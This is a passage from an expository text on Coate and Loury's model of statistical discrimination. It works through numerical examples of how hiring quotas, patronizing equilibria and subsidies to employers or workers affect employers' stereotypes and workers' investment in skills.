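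From these cases Coate and Loury drew a rule of thumb. The quota will eliminate the stereotype if the test is a poor indicator of who has invested, or if becoming qualified is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is at its strongest. In the first case, changing the standard barely changes the reward for being qualified, so investment hardly responds and rationing dominates. In the second, too few workers are close to changing their minds about investing.

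If costs are evenly spread and the benefit of investing never exceeds the average cost, at most half of either group will become qualified. The rule of thumb therefore guarantees equality most easily in labour markets where everyone has only a weak incentive to acquire the skill.

The rule is stricter than it needs to be, though. The example fails both halves of it. The worst score proves that a worker is unqualified, so φ(0) is infinite, and investing can be worth 5/6 when the average cost is 1/2. Yet condition (5) holds. With these signals and costs it simplifies to

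1 > (20/3)s(1 − 2s),

and the right-hand side never exceeds 5/6, which it reaches at s = 1/4. The acceptance rate is

p̂(s) = (1 − s)²[1 + (20/3)s²],

which falls all the way from 1 to 0. The margin is not wide. If the good job were worth more than 2 instead of 5/3, p̂ would rise over a stretch of standards around 1/4, and Proposition 2 would no longer apply.

### The example under a quota

Proposition 2 describes where the process can settle, and the step-by-step revision of beliefs shows how it gets there. As an approximation, suppose W's are such a large majority that employers leave the standard for W's at 1/2. If W's were 99% of workers, employers' best response in the first round would be to raise it to about 0.516. In each round, employers set a standard for B's that they expect will give two-thirds of B's the good job, and B's respond to that standard.

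| Round | Share of B's that employers believe are qualified | Standard for B's | Share of B's who invest | Share of B's who get the good job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.18 | 50% | 82% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.33 | 74% | 77% |
| 3 | 74% | 0.45 | 83% | 71% |
| 4 | 83% | 0.50 | 83% | 67% |

An employer who is certain that no B is qualified has no reason to prefer B's with higher scores. We assume that in the first round employers prefer them anyway, as they would if they had the slightest doubt. Half the B's then invest, and more of them pass than employers expected. Employers therefore raise their opinion of B's, and with it the standard. The higher standard raises investment again, because the standard for B's is still below 1/2, where investment peaks.

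The standard for B's drops from 1 to 0.18 when the quota takes effect, then climbs towards 1/2. In this example employers lower their standards, as critics of affirmative action say, and in the first round they give the good job to many unqualified B's. By the fourth round the quota barely constrains employers, and the process ends with B's facing the same standard as W's and passing it equally often.

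The quota could also end earlier. Without it, beliefs above five-eighths (62.5%) rise to five-sixths, so if the regulator lifted it after the second round, when the belief is 74%, B's would continue to catch up. Lifting it after the first round, at 50%, would send the belief back to zero.

### When a lower standard always helps

The Coate–Loury quota can fail because a lower standard helps unqualified workers as well as qualified ones. *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* avoids this problem by treating skill as fixed. Men and women are equally likely to be qualified, and a qualified worker's only difficult choice is whether to accept a low-paid job that anyone can do or wait for a better one. If qualified women expect to be turned down for the better jobs, they take the low-paid ones and leave the pool of job-seekers. The remaining women are then less qualified on average, so firms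 set them a higher standard.

A hiring quota forces firms to lower the standard they set for women. Qualified women then have a better chance of a good job than qualified men, so they have more reason to keep looking for one, and the pool of women looking for work improves. The quota eliminates every equilibrium that treats the groups differently. A lower standard always strengthens this incentive to keep looking because it raises a qualified worker's chance of success, whereas in Coate and Loury's model the incentive depends on the gap between a qualified and an unqualified worker's chances, which a lower standard can shrink.

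### Equal but low

Proposition 2 guarantees only that employers' beliefs about the two groups will be equal. Coate and Loury warn in a footnote that the quota might achieve this by lowering their opinion of W's instead of raising their opinion of B's.

In the example, if there are fewer than five W's for every B, an employer who believes that no B is qualified loses least by giving nobody the good job. It has to place the same share of B's as of W's, and a qualified W earns it x_q, one-fifth of what it loses by placing an unqualified B. Even if every W it placed were qualified, the gains would not cover the losses. W's then have no reason to invest, employers come to believe that nobody in either group is qualified, and this belief is stable. Both acceptance rates are zero. B's are no better off than before, while W's and employers have lost everything they gained from the good jobs.

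Echenique and Li (2022) find a similar risk in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, where an employer promotes one of two workers and pays for any information it gathers about them. To save on attention, it may favour the worker it expects to have made an effort unless the other proves strictly more productive, and this bias discourages the other from trying. A quota requiring equal chances of promotion removes these discriminatory equilibria and, unlike Coate and Loury's quota, never creates new ones in which the employer patronises the weaker group. But when attention is costly enough, neither worker makes the effort in the only impartial equilibrium. In part of that range, there is also a discriminatory equilibrium in which one worker makes the effort and the employer earns more, so the quota replaces an equilibrium where one worker tries with one where neither does.

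## The three-result test: how the quota can fail

Proposition 2 covers markets in which a higher standard always goes with a lower acceptance rate. For other markets, Coate and Loury first worked through an example in which a test has only three possible results, before proving anything general. In this example, the quota equalises the two groups' acceptance rates, but fewer B's may become qualified than before.

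### Pass, fail or unclear

Scores run from 0 to 1, as before. A qualified worker's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between θ_q and 1, and an unqualified worker's anywhere between 0 and θ_u. Because θ_u is higher than θ_q, the two ranges overlap. Only qualified workers can score above the overlap, which amounts to a pass, and only unqualified workers can score below it, which amounts to a fail. Scores inside the overlap are unclear. The likelihood ratio φ is the same throughout the overlap, so the employer learns no more from a high unclear score than from a low one.

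Let p_q be the chance that a qualified worker gets an unclear result and p_u the chance that an unqualified worker does. In a footnote, Coate and Loury suggest trying p_q = 0.3 and p_u = 0.2, which puts the overlap between about 0.55 and 0.68.

| | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified worker | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Unqualified worker | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Without a quota, employers give the good job to everyone who passes and to nobody who fails, so they only have to decide what to do about unclear results. Coate and Loury call an employer liberal towards a group if it gives the good job to the group's workers with unclear results, and conservative if it does not. A liberal employer sets the standard s at θ_q, and a conservative one sets it at θ_u.

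The employer's rule from the general model settles the choice. For an unclear result φ is p_u/p_q, and solving the rule for π gives the lowest belief at which an employer will be liberal:

π̂ = φ/(r + φ).

Here φ is 2/3. Coate and Loury also set the payoff ratio r at 2/3, so π̂ is 1/2. Employers give a group the benefit of the doubt if they think at least half its members are qualified.

Workers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the gain from investing is also the share who invest. Under liberal treatment, a qualified worker is certain of the good job and an unqualified one gets it with probability p_u. Under conservative treatment, a qualified worker gets it with probability 1 − p_q and an unqualified one never does. The shares who invest are therefore

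π_l = ω(1 − p_u) under liberal treatment, and π_c = ω(1 − p_q) under conservative treatment.

Liberal treatment produces more investment here because qualified workers get unclear results more often than unqualified ones. Accepting those results raises a qualified worker's chances by 30 percentage points and an unqualified worker's by only 20.

If π_c is below π̂ and π_l is above it, liberal and conservative treatment each lead a group to invest at a rate that justifies the treatment. For example, when the good job is worth ω = 0.7, 56% of a group invest if employers are liberal and 49% if they are conservative, while π̂ is 50%. If employers are liberal towards W's and conservative towards B's, a W with an unclear result is qualified with probability 65.6% and a B with an unclear result with probability 59.0%. The employer needs 60% to break even. Employers give the good job to 64.8% of W's,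 made up of the 56% who are qualified and a fifth of the 44% who are not, but to only 34.3% of B's, the qualified ones who pass.

This pair of beliefs is locally stable, because a small enough mistake about B's leaves employers' treatment of them unchanged. But if employers overestimated the share of qualified B's by slightly more than one percentage point, they would turn liberal, 56% of B's would invest, and the stereotype would disappear without any policy. Kim and Loury (2018) object that static models can make a bad equilibrium look like a bubble that would burst when expectations change, and so understate what a disadvantaged group has to overcome. They therefore built a dynamic version of the Coate–Loury model. The small margin is specific to these numbers, and other tests produce much wider ones.

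### How employers close the gap

Now a regulator requires equal acceptance rates. Employers lose least by first accepting B's with unclear test results. They expect to lose about 1.6% of x_u, the loss from a bad placement, on each one. If they believe that 49% of B's are qualified, this step should raise B's acceptance rate to 59.2%, still 5.6 points below W's.

If employers could stop there, the quota would succeed. B's would face the same liberal treatment as W's, 56% of them would invest, and 64.8% would get the good job. But the quota applies to the rates employers expect given their current beliefs, and they do not yet believe that B's will respond this way. They can close the remaining gap in two ways, both of which cost more. They can accept some B's who failed, losing x_u on each, or turn away some unclear W's, forgoing an average of 9.4% of x_u on each.

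Turning away an unclear W costs less than a tenth as much as accepting a failing B, but W's are far more numerous, so employers must turn away many more of them to move the group's acceptance rate by the same amount. Suppose 95% of workers are W's, so that 10,000 workers include 9,500 W's and 500 B's. To close the gap by one percentage point, employers can accept 5 failing B's at a cost of 5x_u or turn away 95 unclear W's at a cost of about 8.9x_u, so they accept the failing B's.

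In general, employers prefer this when

λ[ξ_l x_q − (1 − ξ_l)x_u] > (1 − λ)x_u,

where ξ_l is the probability that an unclear W is qualified. The left side is the cost of lowering W's rate by a given amount and the right side is the cost of raising B's rate by the same amount. Dividing by x_u and rearranging gives λ > 1/[ξ_l(1 + r)], which is about 0.914 here.

Below that value, the same quota works. If W's are 90% of workers, employers close the remaining gap by turning away about 22% of unclear W's. B's then face plain liberal treatment, and 56% of them invest. W's investment dips to 54.5% for one round before recovering, and after a few small corrections both groups settle at 56%. So the quota can remove the stereotype when B's make up 10% of the workforce but fail when they make up 5%, even though the workers themselves are the same.

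An employer loses x_u for certain by placing a B worker who fails the test, so it would rather pay any fine smaller than x_u for each missing placement, if the model allowed this.

### Two ways to have equal rates

Return to the case where W's are 95% of workers. Employers keep treating W's liberally, accept every B with a pass or an unclear result, and accept a share α of the B's who fail. Coate and Loury call this patronizing the failing workers. The value of α comes from the quota, and it is easiest to find by comparing the workers employers turn away. Among W's these are the unqualified workers who fail, a share (1 − π_l)(1 − p_u) of the group. Among B's they are the unqualified workers who fail and are not patronized, a share (1 − π_b)(1 − p_u)(1 − α). Setting the two equal gives

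α = (π_l − π_b)/(1 − π_b).

The lower employers' opinion of B's, the more failing B's they must accept.

A B worker who invests is now certain to get the good job. One who does not invest gets it for certain after an unclear result and with probability α after failing. Investing therefore helps only if the worker would otherwise have failed the test and been denied the job, so the gain from it is ω(1 − p_u)(1 − α), or (1 − α)π_l. The share of B's who invest equals this gain.

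Accepting unclear results helps qualified workers more than unqualified ones, so it raises the gain from investing. Only unqualified workers fail, so accepting failing results lowers that gain. In terms of the general model, the incentive to invest is greatest at the standard θ_q, and the quota has pushed employers' standard below it.

For the belief about B's to be correct, π_b must equal (1 − α)π_l. Substituting the formula for α gives

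π_b(1 − π_b) = π_l(1 − π_l).

This equation has two solutions, which Fang and Moro also set out. In one, π_b equals π_l, α is zero, and employers treat both groups alike. In the other, π_b equals 1 − π_l. If π_l is 56%, π_b can be 56% or 44%.

The two outcomes give the same acceptance rate because in one of them more B's fail the test, but employers accept some of those who fail. Only unqualified workers fail. When 56% of B's are qualified, fewer fail, and employers turn away all who do. When 44% are qualified, more fail, but employers accept 21.4% of them. In both cases employers turn away 35.2% of the group and accept 64.8%.

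The second solution is worse than the first only if π_l is more than 1/2. The average worker's cost is 1/2, and π_l is the most that investing can be worth, so the condition means that investing is worthwhile for the average worker when the incentive is strongest. This is the rule of thumb that follows Proposition 2. It was stricter than necessary in the continuous example, but here it is exact. If π_l is at most 1/2, the acceptance rate never rises with the standard, and the quota leads employers to the same belief about both groups. If π_l is more than 1/2, lowering the standard over some range just below θ_q also lowers the acceptance rate, because it discourages enough investment to outweigh the easier entry.

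With the numbers above, that range is small. If employers begin with liberal treatment and then accept a growing share of the B's who fail, and B's respond, the acceptance rate falls from 64.8% to 64.3%, then returns to 64.8% once employers accept 21.4% of those who fail. This dip of half a percentage point is enough to allow a second outcome in which a fifth fewer B's are qualified.

### Why the equal outcome does not last

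To find which outcome lasts, Coate and Loury use the same step-by-step revision of beliefs as before. Under the quota it gives

π_b(next) = π_l(1 − π_l)/[1 − π_b(now)].

| Round | Share of B's that employers believe are qualified | Share of failing B's they accept | Share of B's who invest | Share of B's who get the good job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 13.7% | 48.3% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 14.9% | 47.7% | 64.4% |
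| 3 | 47.7% | 15.9% | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| 10 | 44.9% | 20.1% | 44.7% | 64.7% |
| Eventually | 44% | 21.4% | 44% | 64.8% |

In the first round, employers expect 49% of B's to be qualified but find that only 48.3% are, because some have decided that investing is no longer worthwhile. Employers conclude that they must accept a few more failing B's to meet the quota, and this discourages a few more B's from investing. In the continuous example, employers found more qualified B's than they expected, and their opinion of B's rose.

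A regulator who counts only acceptance rates would see almost none of this. W's acceptance rate stays at 64.8% throughout, while B's rises from 34.3% to 64.3% in one round and then gradually reaches 64.8%. Over the same period, the share of qualified B's falls by five percentage points.

The 44% outcome is stable because errors shrink near it. If employers' belief is slightly off, about 79% of the error remains after each round. Near 56%, errors grow by about 27% a round. If employers reach equality but then come to believe that only 55% of B's are qualified, they accept 2.2% of the B's who fail. This reduces investment to 54.8%, and the belief keeps falling until it reaches 44%. An overestimate also leads to 44%. If employers believe that 57% of B's are qualified, they expect to accept too many of them, so they turn away a few with unclear results. Investment then drops to 55.8%, just below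 the W's share, and the decline starts from there.

Coate and Loury's Proposition 3 covers the case where π_c is below π̂, π_l is above both π̂ and one-half, and W's are a large enough share of the workforce. In the only stable equilibrium under the quota, employers still believe, correctly, that a smaller share of B's than of W's is qualified. The share of qualified B's may also be lower than without the quota. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium, and they also prove that such equilibria can arise with smoothly varying test scores. People may not behave as the proposition predicts. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) found in *Experimenting with affirmative action* that laboratory subjects reproduced most features of the equal outcome but departed from the patronizing one.

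### When the regulator lifts the quota

Employers believe that 44% of B's invest, which is below the 50% they need to be liberal. If the regulator removes the quota, employers go back to turning away every B with an unclear result. B's acceptance rate falls from 64.8% to 34.3%, and the share who invest rises from 44% to 49%. The original stereotype returns, so B's keep their higher acceptance rate only while the quota is in force.

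This can happen even if the stereotype does not get worse under the quota. Suppose the good job is worth 0.65 instead of 0.7, and W's are 98% of workers. W's now invest at a rate of 52% and B's start at 45.5%. Employers have to patronize fewer failing B's, eventually 7.7% of them, and B's investment rate rises slowly to 48%. Employers think better of B's than before, but 48% is still below the 50% dividing line, so when the quota ends, employers become conservative again and B's return to 45.5%.

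In Coate and Loury's test, the stereotype gets worse if π_l + π_c is greater than 1, which with these values of p_q and p_u means that the value of the job, ω, is above 2/3. Employers patronize only if ω is between 0.5/(λ − 0.2) and 5/7, where λ is W's share of the workforce. Below that range, employers would rather turn away W's, and above it, even conservative treatment would lead more than half of B's to invest. If W's are 95% of the workforce, the lower limit is also 2/3, so any ω that leads to patronizing also worsens the stereotype. If they are 98%, the lower limit is 0.641, so patronizing can occur without worsening the stereotype.

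Because these ranges are narrow, the table varies the example's numbers to show how much the results depend on them. It keeps W's at 98% of workers, but the exact share does not affect the results once it is high enough for employers to prefer accepting failing B's.

| Unclear results among qualified / unqualified workers | ω | r | Belief needed for liberal treatment | W's who invest | B's who invest before the quota | B's who invest under the quota | B's who invest after it ends |
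|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 20% | 0.70 | 2/3 | 50% | 56% | 49% | 44% | 49% |
| 30% / 20% | 0.65 | 2/3 | 50% | 52% | 45.5% | 48% | 45.5% |
| 30% / 20% | 0.64 | 3/4 | 47.1% | 51.2% | 44.8% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| 30% / 20% | 0.60 | 4/5 | 45.5% | 48% | 42% | 48% | 48% |
| 50% / 10% | 0.90 | 0.12 | 62.5% | 81% | 45% | 19% | 45% |

When ω is 0.60, investing is never worth more than the average cost, so the rule of thumb applies and the quota brings the B's up to the same level as the W's.

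The case with ω at 0.64 is more surprising. The quota never produces equal investment while it is in force, because employers keep patronizing B's, and B's investment stops at 48.8% while W's stays at 51.2%. But employers lose slightly less from a bad placement relative to what they gain from a good one, so they need to believe only that 47.1% of a group is qualified before they will treat it liberally. B's pass that level in the ninth round. If the regulator lifts the quota after that, employers stop accepting B's who fail but keep accepting those with unclear results, and B's investment rises to 51.2%. If she lifts it earlier, B's investment falls back to 44.8%. A temporary quota can therefore have a permanent effect even when it leads to a patronizing equilibrium, so a regulator cannot tell from that equilibrium alone what will happen when she removes the quota.

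The last row shows how much damage the quota can do. Half of qualified workers get an unclear result, but only a tenth of unqualified workers do, and the good job is worth 0.9. Before the quota, 81% of W's and 45% of B's invest. Employers would have to overestimate B's by 17.5 percentage points before they turned liberal, so this stereotype is much harder to correct by accident than the one in the main case. Under the quota, B's investment drops to 28% in the first round and settles at 19%. To match the W's acceptance rate of 82.9%, employers give the good job to more than three-quarters of the B's who fail. They lose over 60% of x_u on the average B, and accept this only because B's are so few and the rule leaves them no choice. The case is a poor guide to what real employers would do, since few would knowingly place so many unqualified people without first looking for a way round the rule.

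### Who gains

Although B's invest less in the main case, every B is better off while the quota lasts. Before the quota, a qualified B had a 70% chance of the good job and an unqualified B had none. Under the patronizing equilibrium, a qualified B is certain to get the job and an unqualified B has a 37% chance. B's whose cost lies between 0.44 and 0.49 stop investing, and they gain too, because not investing is now the better choice for them.

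After subtracting the cost of investing, the average B's expected gain rises from 0.12 to 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the average W. B's do better than W's because they get the good job equally often and spend less on becoming qualified. They would therefore lose by moving to the equal outcome, where their average gain would be the same as that of W's. A policy meant to end unequal treatment can thus give the group it favours a reason to want unequal treatment to continue.

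Employers bear the cost. In the main case, their average profit on a B drops from 23% of x_u to 9%, while their profit on a W stays at 29%. They would also earn 29% on B's if B's were treated the same as W's and invested as much, but no employer can bring about that outcome alone.

Fang and Moro attribute the benefit for B's to the model's assumption that wages are fixed. The good job becomes easier for B's to get and pays the same as before, so in this model the policy can only help them. Fang and Moro see this as a weakness, because a quota changes how profitable it is to employ workers from each group, and a competitive labour market would probably pass some of that change on to wages.

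## How general the failure is

In the three-result test, the likelihood ratio φ jumps where the unclear scores begin and end. Coate and Loury expected readers to suspect that the quota fails only because of these jumps, so they proved that employers can also end up patronizing B's when scores and costs vary smoothly. Their proof treats the quota as a set of prices.

### A hidden tax and subsidy

To solve the employer's problem under the quota, Coate and Loury attach a multiplier, γ, to the requirement of equal acceptance rates and maximise

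(1 − λ)P(s_b, π_b) + λP(s_w, π_w) + γ[p(s_b, π_b) − p(s_w, π_w)].

The multiplier measures how fast the employer's average profit would rise if the regulator let B's acceptance rate fall slightly short of W's. Coate and Loury call it the "shadow price of equality". It is zero if employers hold the same beliefs about both groups and positive if they think B's are less likely to be qualified.

The best standards then satisfy two conditions:

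- for W's, (x_q − γ/λ)/(x_u + γ/λ) = [(1 − π_w)/π_w] φ(s_w)
- for B's, (x_q + γ/(1 − λ))/(x_u − γ/(1 − λ)) = [(1 − π_b)/π_b] φ(s_b)

Without a quota, the left-hand side of both would be r = x_q/x_u. With a quota, the employer acts as if it paid a tax of γ/λ for each W it puts in the good job and received a subsidy of γ/(1 − λ) for each B, so it raises the standard for W's and lowers it for B's. Because the acceptance rates are equal, these imaginary taxes and subsidies cancel out. In Echenique and Li's model, a quota also acts as a subsidy for promoting the minority but creates no patronizing equilibrium, so the subsidy alone does not cause the failure.

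The subsidy is λ/(1 − λ) times the tax. If the groups are the same size, the two are equal. If W's are 95% of workers, the subsidy is 19 times the tax, so the standard for B's falls a long way while the standard for W's hardly moves.

The tax also explains why W's had to make up more than about 91% of workers in the main case of the three-result test. Below that share, a subsidy large enough to make employers accept B's who failed the test meant a tax on each W that was larger than the profit from a W with an unclear result.

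### Proposition 4

Coate and Loury assume that F_q and F_u are continuously differentiable, as is G over the range of possible incentives, that φ falls strictly as the signal rises, and that becoming qualified takes everyone some effort. They also require p̂, the acceptance rate once beliefs are correct, to rise with the standard somewhere between 0 and ŝ. Proposition 4 states that there is then a nonempty open set of values of (λ, ω, r) for which the quota has an equilibrium with a negative stereotype about B's. If such an equilibrium exists for one value of λ, it also exists for every larger one with the same ω and r. Because the set is open, such an equilibrium still exists after slight changes to all three values, so it does not depend on a coincidence in the numbers.

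The proof begins at a standard where p̂ is rising. Coate and Loury choose the payoffs so that, without a quota, employers would hold both groups to this standard and have correct beliefs about both. They then raise γ from zero and follow the two groups along the workers' curve, WW. The subsidy lowers the standard for B's and the tax raises it for W's, though only slightly if W's are numerous enough.

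At first, the acceptance rate for B's falls below the rate for W's, because a lower standard discourages so many B's from investing that fewer of them get the good job. But as the subsidy approaches x_u, employers stop caring whether a B is qualified, the standard for B's approaches zero, and nearly all B's are accepted. Their acceptance rate moves continuously from below the W rate to above it, so at some point the two must be equal. At that point the quota is satisfied, the standards differ, and employers correctly believe that a smaller share of B's than of W's is qualified.

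### A smooth example

Some invented numbers show what such an equilibrium looks like. Let f_q = 3θ² and f_u = 3(1 − θ)². This test is more accurate than the one in the earlier smooth example: at a standard of 1/2, a qualified worker passes with probability 7/8 instead of 3/4, and an unqualified worker with probability 1/8 instead of 1/4. Costs again range evenly from 0 to 1, and the good job is worth ω = 1.2. The share who invest is 3.6s(1 − s), and the acceptance rate is

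p̂(s) = (1 − s)³ + 10.8s²(1 − s)².

As the standard rises from 0, this rate drops from 100% to about 79% at 0.18, climbs to 84% at 0.39 and then falls to zero. (At a score of 0, φ is infinite, which Coate and Loury's conditions rule out, but it is possible to calculate the equilibria directly.)

Let r = 1, so that employers accept anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. Without a quota, they set a standard of 1/3, 80% of workers invest, and 83% get the good job. Employers who revise their beliefs step by step reach this outcome from any starting point between 0% and 100%, so no stereotype about B's could last without the quota, though one can last under it.

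| W's share of workers | Tax per W, as a share of x_u | Subsidy per B, as a share of x_u | Standard for W's | Standard for B's | W's who are qualified | B's who are qualified | Acceptance rate of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 80% | 28% | 83% |
| 95% | 5% | 99% | 0.34 | 0.09 | 81% | 28% | 83% |
| 80% | 25% | 99% | 0.36 | 0.08 | 83% | 27% | 84% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.21 | 90% | 59% | 79% |

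When B's are few, nearly all the adjustment is to their standard. When the groups are equal in size, both standards move a long way, and W's invest more because their standard has risen towards the level at which the incentive to invest is strongest. The first three rows are extreme, since the weakest B whom employers accept has less than a 1 in 200 chance of being qualified.

With these signals, costs and reward, the proof works for any payoff ratio r from about 0.4 to 19, provided B's are few enough. The reward matters more than r. If the good job were worth less than about 0.97, p̂ would fall throughout and Proposition 2 would guarantee equal beliefs.

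### What the proof leaves open

Proposition 4 establishes only that an unequal equilibrium exists. A quota always permits an equal equilibrium too. In the example, if B's are a very small minority, there is also an equilibrium in which employers correctly believe that B's are more likely than W's to invest. Employers hold B's to a standard of about 0.45, and 89% of B's invest, compared with 80% of W's.

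Coate and Loury did not prove which of these outcomes would last when scores vary smoothly. The revision process shows which ones last if B's are so few that the standard for W's doesn't change. If employers slightly underestimate how many B's invest, they lower the standard to keep the expected acceptance rate equal, and fewer B's invest. When p̂ is rising at the original standard, investment falls by more than the employers' mistake, so the mistake grows. The condition that produces the patronizing equilibrium therefore also makes the equal one unstable. In the example, errors near 28% and 89% shrink by half or more in each round, but an error near 80% grows by half, so a small mistake in either direction there is enough to separate the groups.

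This answer depends on employers revising their beliefs in that mechanical way. *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination*, another paper on quotas, also leaves open how the market would get from one state to another.

The proposition also doesn't show that B's would be better qualified without the quota. Its proof starts from a point where the groups are equal, but a regulator would presumably act because they are unequal. If B's began in a very bad equilibrium, a patronizing one could be an improvement. Coate and Loury accept that a patronizing equilibrium might raise employers' opinion of B's enough for the groups to become equal once the policy ended, as happened in one variant of the three-result test. Fang and Moro make a similar point about a later model with flexible wages, where the effect of a quota is hard to judge because it depends on which equilibrium people would have reached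 with and without the quota.

To find out how often real labour markets meet the condition, someone would have to measure how investment responds to the reward and how accurately employers can judge workers. Coate and Loury estimated neither. *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* remarks that most applied theory on affirmative action aims to point out potential unintended effects. Proposition 4 does this too, and it gives a regulator a reason to check these quantities before assuming that a quota will work.

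### When the groups really do differ

So far the groups have had identical costs. Coate and Loury also consider the case where B's have higher costs of becoming qualified, perhaps because they went to worse schools. Employers then have a realistic view of B's, and each group is in the best equilibrium open to it. Coate and Loury assume that p̂ falls throughout for both groups, which rules out the kind of failure in Proposition 4. Even so, a modest policy that only narrows the difference in acceptance rates can widen the difference in qualifications.

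The outcome depends on where the standards are relative to ŝ. The policy lowers the standard for B's and raises it for W's. If both standards start below ŝ, this weakens the incentive for B's and strengthens it for W's. More B's and fewer W's get the good job, but the gap in qualifications grows.

The earlier smooth test, with densities 2θ and 2(1 − θ), illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the good job is worth 5/3, r = 1, and W's are 90% of workers. W's costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and B's from 0 to 1.25. Without any policy, the standards are 0.3 for W's and 0.375 for B's, both below ŝ = 1/2.

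| Policy | W's who get the good job | B's who get the good job | W's who are qualified | B's who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 68.4% | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| Halve the gap in acceptance rates | 78.2% | 73.2% | 70.9% | 54.5% |
| Equalise acceptance rates | 78.0% | 78.0% | 71.8% | 41.8% |

Halving the gap in acceptance rates more than doubles the gap in qualifications, from 7.5 percentage points to 16.4. Closing it completely widens the qualifications gap to 30 points. More than half of that gap appeared after the policy began, but someone who saw only the last row might conclude that B's had been much less capable all along.

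If both standards start above ŝ, the same policy has the opposite effect. The standard for B's falls towards ŝ, where the incentive to invest is strongest, and the standard for W's rises further above it, so the gaps in jobs and in qualifications both narrow. A policy can therefore do more for B's skills in a job that most qualified people fail to get than in one that many unqualified people get. If the standard for W's starts below ŝ and the standard for B's starts above it, both groups invest more, and the gap in qualifications can widen or narrow.

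Unlike Coate and Loury's model, *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) examines groups with unequal costs of effort that compete for a limited number of places. If there are more places than low-cost candidates, those candidates have little reason to try hard, because many of their rivals have high costs of effort. In that case, demographic parity makes candidates compete mainly within their own group, which makes those selected better qualified on average. If there are no more places than low-cost candidates, the same rule can make those selected less qualified.

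## Subsidies and gradual targets compared with the quota

The quota works only through employers' standards. Coate and Loury compared it with two payments a government could make each time a B gets the good job, one to the employer and one to the worker. Either payment requires no more information than the quota, because both depend only on who got the job. Neither payment affects W's, whereas the quota raises the standard they must meet.

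In an ordinary market a subsidy has the same effect whichever side receives it, because the price adjusts. In this model equal-pay laws stop the wage from adjusting. Coate and Loury also assume that employers and B's cannot agree to share the subsidy, since no court would enforce such a deal.

### What each payment changes

An employer who receives τ for placing a B gains x_q + τ if the worker is qualified and loses x_u − τ if not. The payoff ratio for B's rises from x_q/x_u to

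(x_q + τ)/(x_u − τ),

so the employer accepts weaker signals from B's, and the employers' curve, EE, shifts down for them. If the B receives τ instead, the good job is worth ω + τ, and the gain from investing becomes

(ω + τ)[F_u(s) − F_q(s)].

The workers' curve, WW, shifts up for B's at every standard between 0 and 1.

A subsidy to either employers or workers can lead employers to lower the standard for B's. When employers receive the subsidy, the WW curve stays the same. Because WW is hump-shaped, a lower standard may increase or reduce investment by B's. When workers receive the subsidy, the EE curve stays the same. Along EE, a lower standard always goes with a higher belief, so employers lower the standard only because more B's have invested.

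This invented example uses the test with densities 2θ and 2(1 − θ) and sets r to 1, so employers set a standard of 1 − π. The good job is worth 25. In each group, 30% of workers have a cost of exactly 10, and the other 70% have costs spread evenly from 0 to 28. Employers hold W's to a standard of 0.4, which makes investing worth 12, and 60% of W's invest. They hold B's to a standard of 0.8, which makes investing worth 8, and 20% of B's invest. Workers with a cost of 10 therefore invest if they are W's but not if they are B's. Both outcomes are stable. Employers would have to believe that more than 27.6% of B's were qualified before that belief would rise to 60% by itself.

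| Policy | Standard for B's | B's who are qualified | B's who get the good job | B's who are qualified after the policy ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 20% | 10% | – |
| Employer receives 5% of x_u | 0.74 | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Employer receives 10% of x_u | 0.36 | 59% | 68% | 60% |
| Employer receives 90% of x_u | 0.18 | 19% | 72% | 20% |
| Worker receives 1 | 0.77 | 23% | 14% | 20% |
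| Worker receives 5 | 0.36 | 64% | 71% | 60% |
| Equal-rate quota | 0.25 | 24% | 65% | 20% |

The quota row assumes that B's are too few to affect the standard for W's.

### Small payments and large ones

Coate and Loury show that if a negative stereotype is stable and some B's are qualified, a small subsidy must raise the share who are qualified, whichever side receives it. Employers lower the standard as more B's invest, and more B's invest as the standard falls. But a small subsidy never raises employers' belief enough for the gain to last after the subsidy ends. In the example, both small payments leave the belief below 27.6%, so it falls back to 20% when the payments stop.

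A large payment to employers can backfire. When the payment is 90% of x_u, an employer loses almost nothing on a bad placement, so it accepts B's with very weak signals. Seven times as many B's get the good job as before, but slightly fewer become qualified. Loury (1992), in *Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action*, had already pointed out the symmetry with discrimination: discrimination lowers skilled workers' chances, while preferences raise unskilled workers' chances.

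Coate and Loury argue that no payment to employers can eliminate the stereotype if employers hold W's to a standard below ŝ, the standard at which the incentive to invest is strongest. Even if employers came to think equally well of both groups, the payment would lead them to set a lower standard for B's. Below ŝ, a lower standard means less investment, so B's would invest less than W's and the employers' belief would be wrong.

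That argument holds only while the payment lasts. In the example, a payment of 10% of x_u raises the share of qualified B's to 59%, just short of the W's 60%. When the payment ends, employers set their standard for B's based on the belief that 59% are qualified, and B's close the remaining gap. A moderate, temporary payment to employers can therefore remove a stereotype, though the regulator has to get the size roughly right. Dianat and colleagues used payments to employers in their laboratory experiments.

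A large payment to workers carries less risk. A payment of 5, a fifth of what the job is worth, leads workers whose cost of qualifying is 10 to qualify, and 64% of B's become qualified. Employers then believe that B's are more likely to be qualified than W's. Coate and Loury propose that the regulator then phase out the payment, so that employers' belief about B's gradually falls to match their belief about W's.

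She could also stop a payment of 5 all at once, but phasing matters for much larger payments. If the payment is above about 17.4, employers come to believe that more than 72.4% of B's are qualified, and they set a standard below 0.28. If the payment then stopped overnight, investing would be worth less than 10 at that standard, so the workers whose cost is 10 would stop investing and the group would fall back to 20% qualified. If the payment shrinks in small steps, employers raise the standard along the way, and those workers keep investing.

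Coate and Loury conclude that paying disadvantaged workers for getting good jobs is generally better for dispelling a stereotype than paying employers for promoting them. They judge the two policies by their effect on beliefs and leave out what each would cost the government.

### Why the quota does worse than a moderate payment

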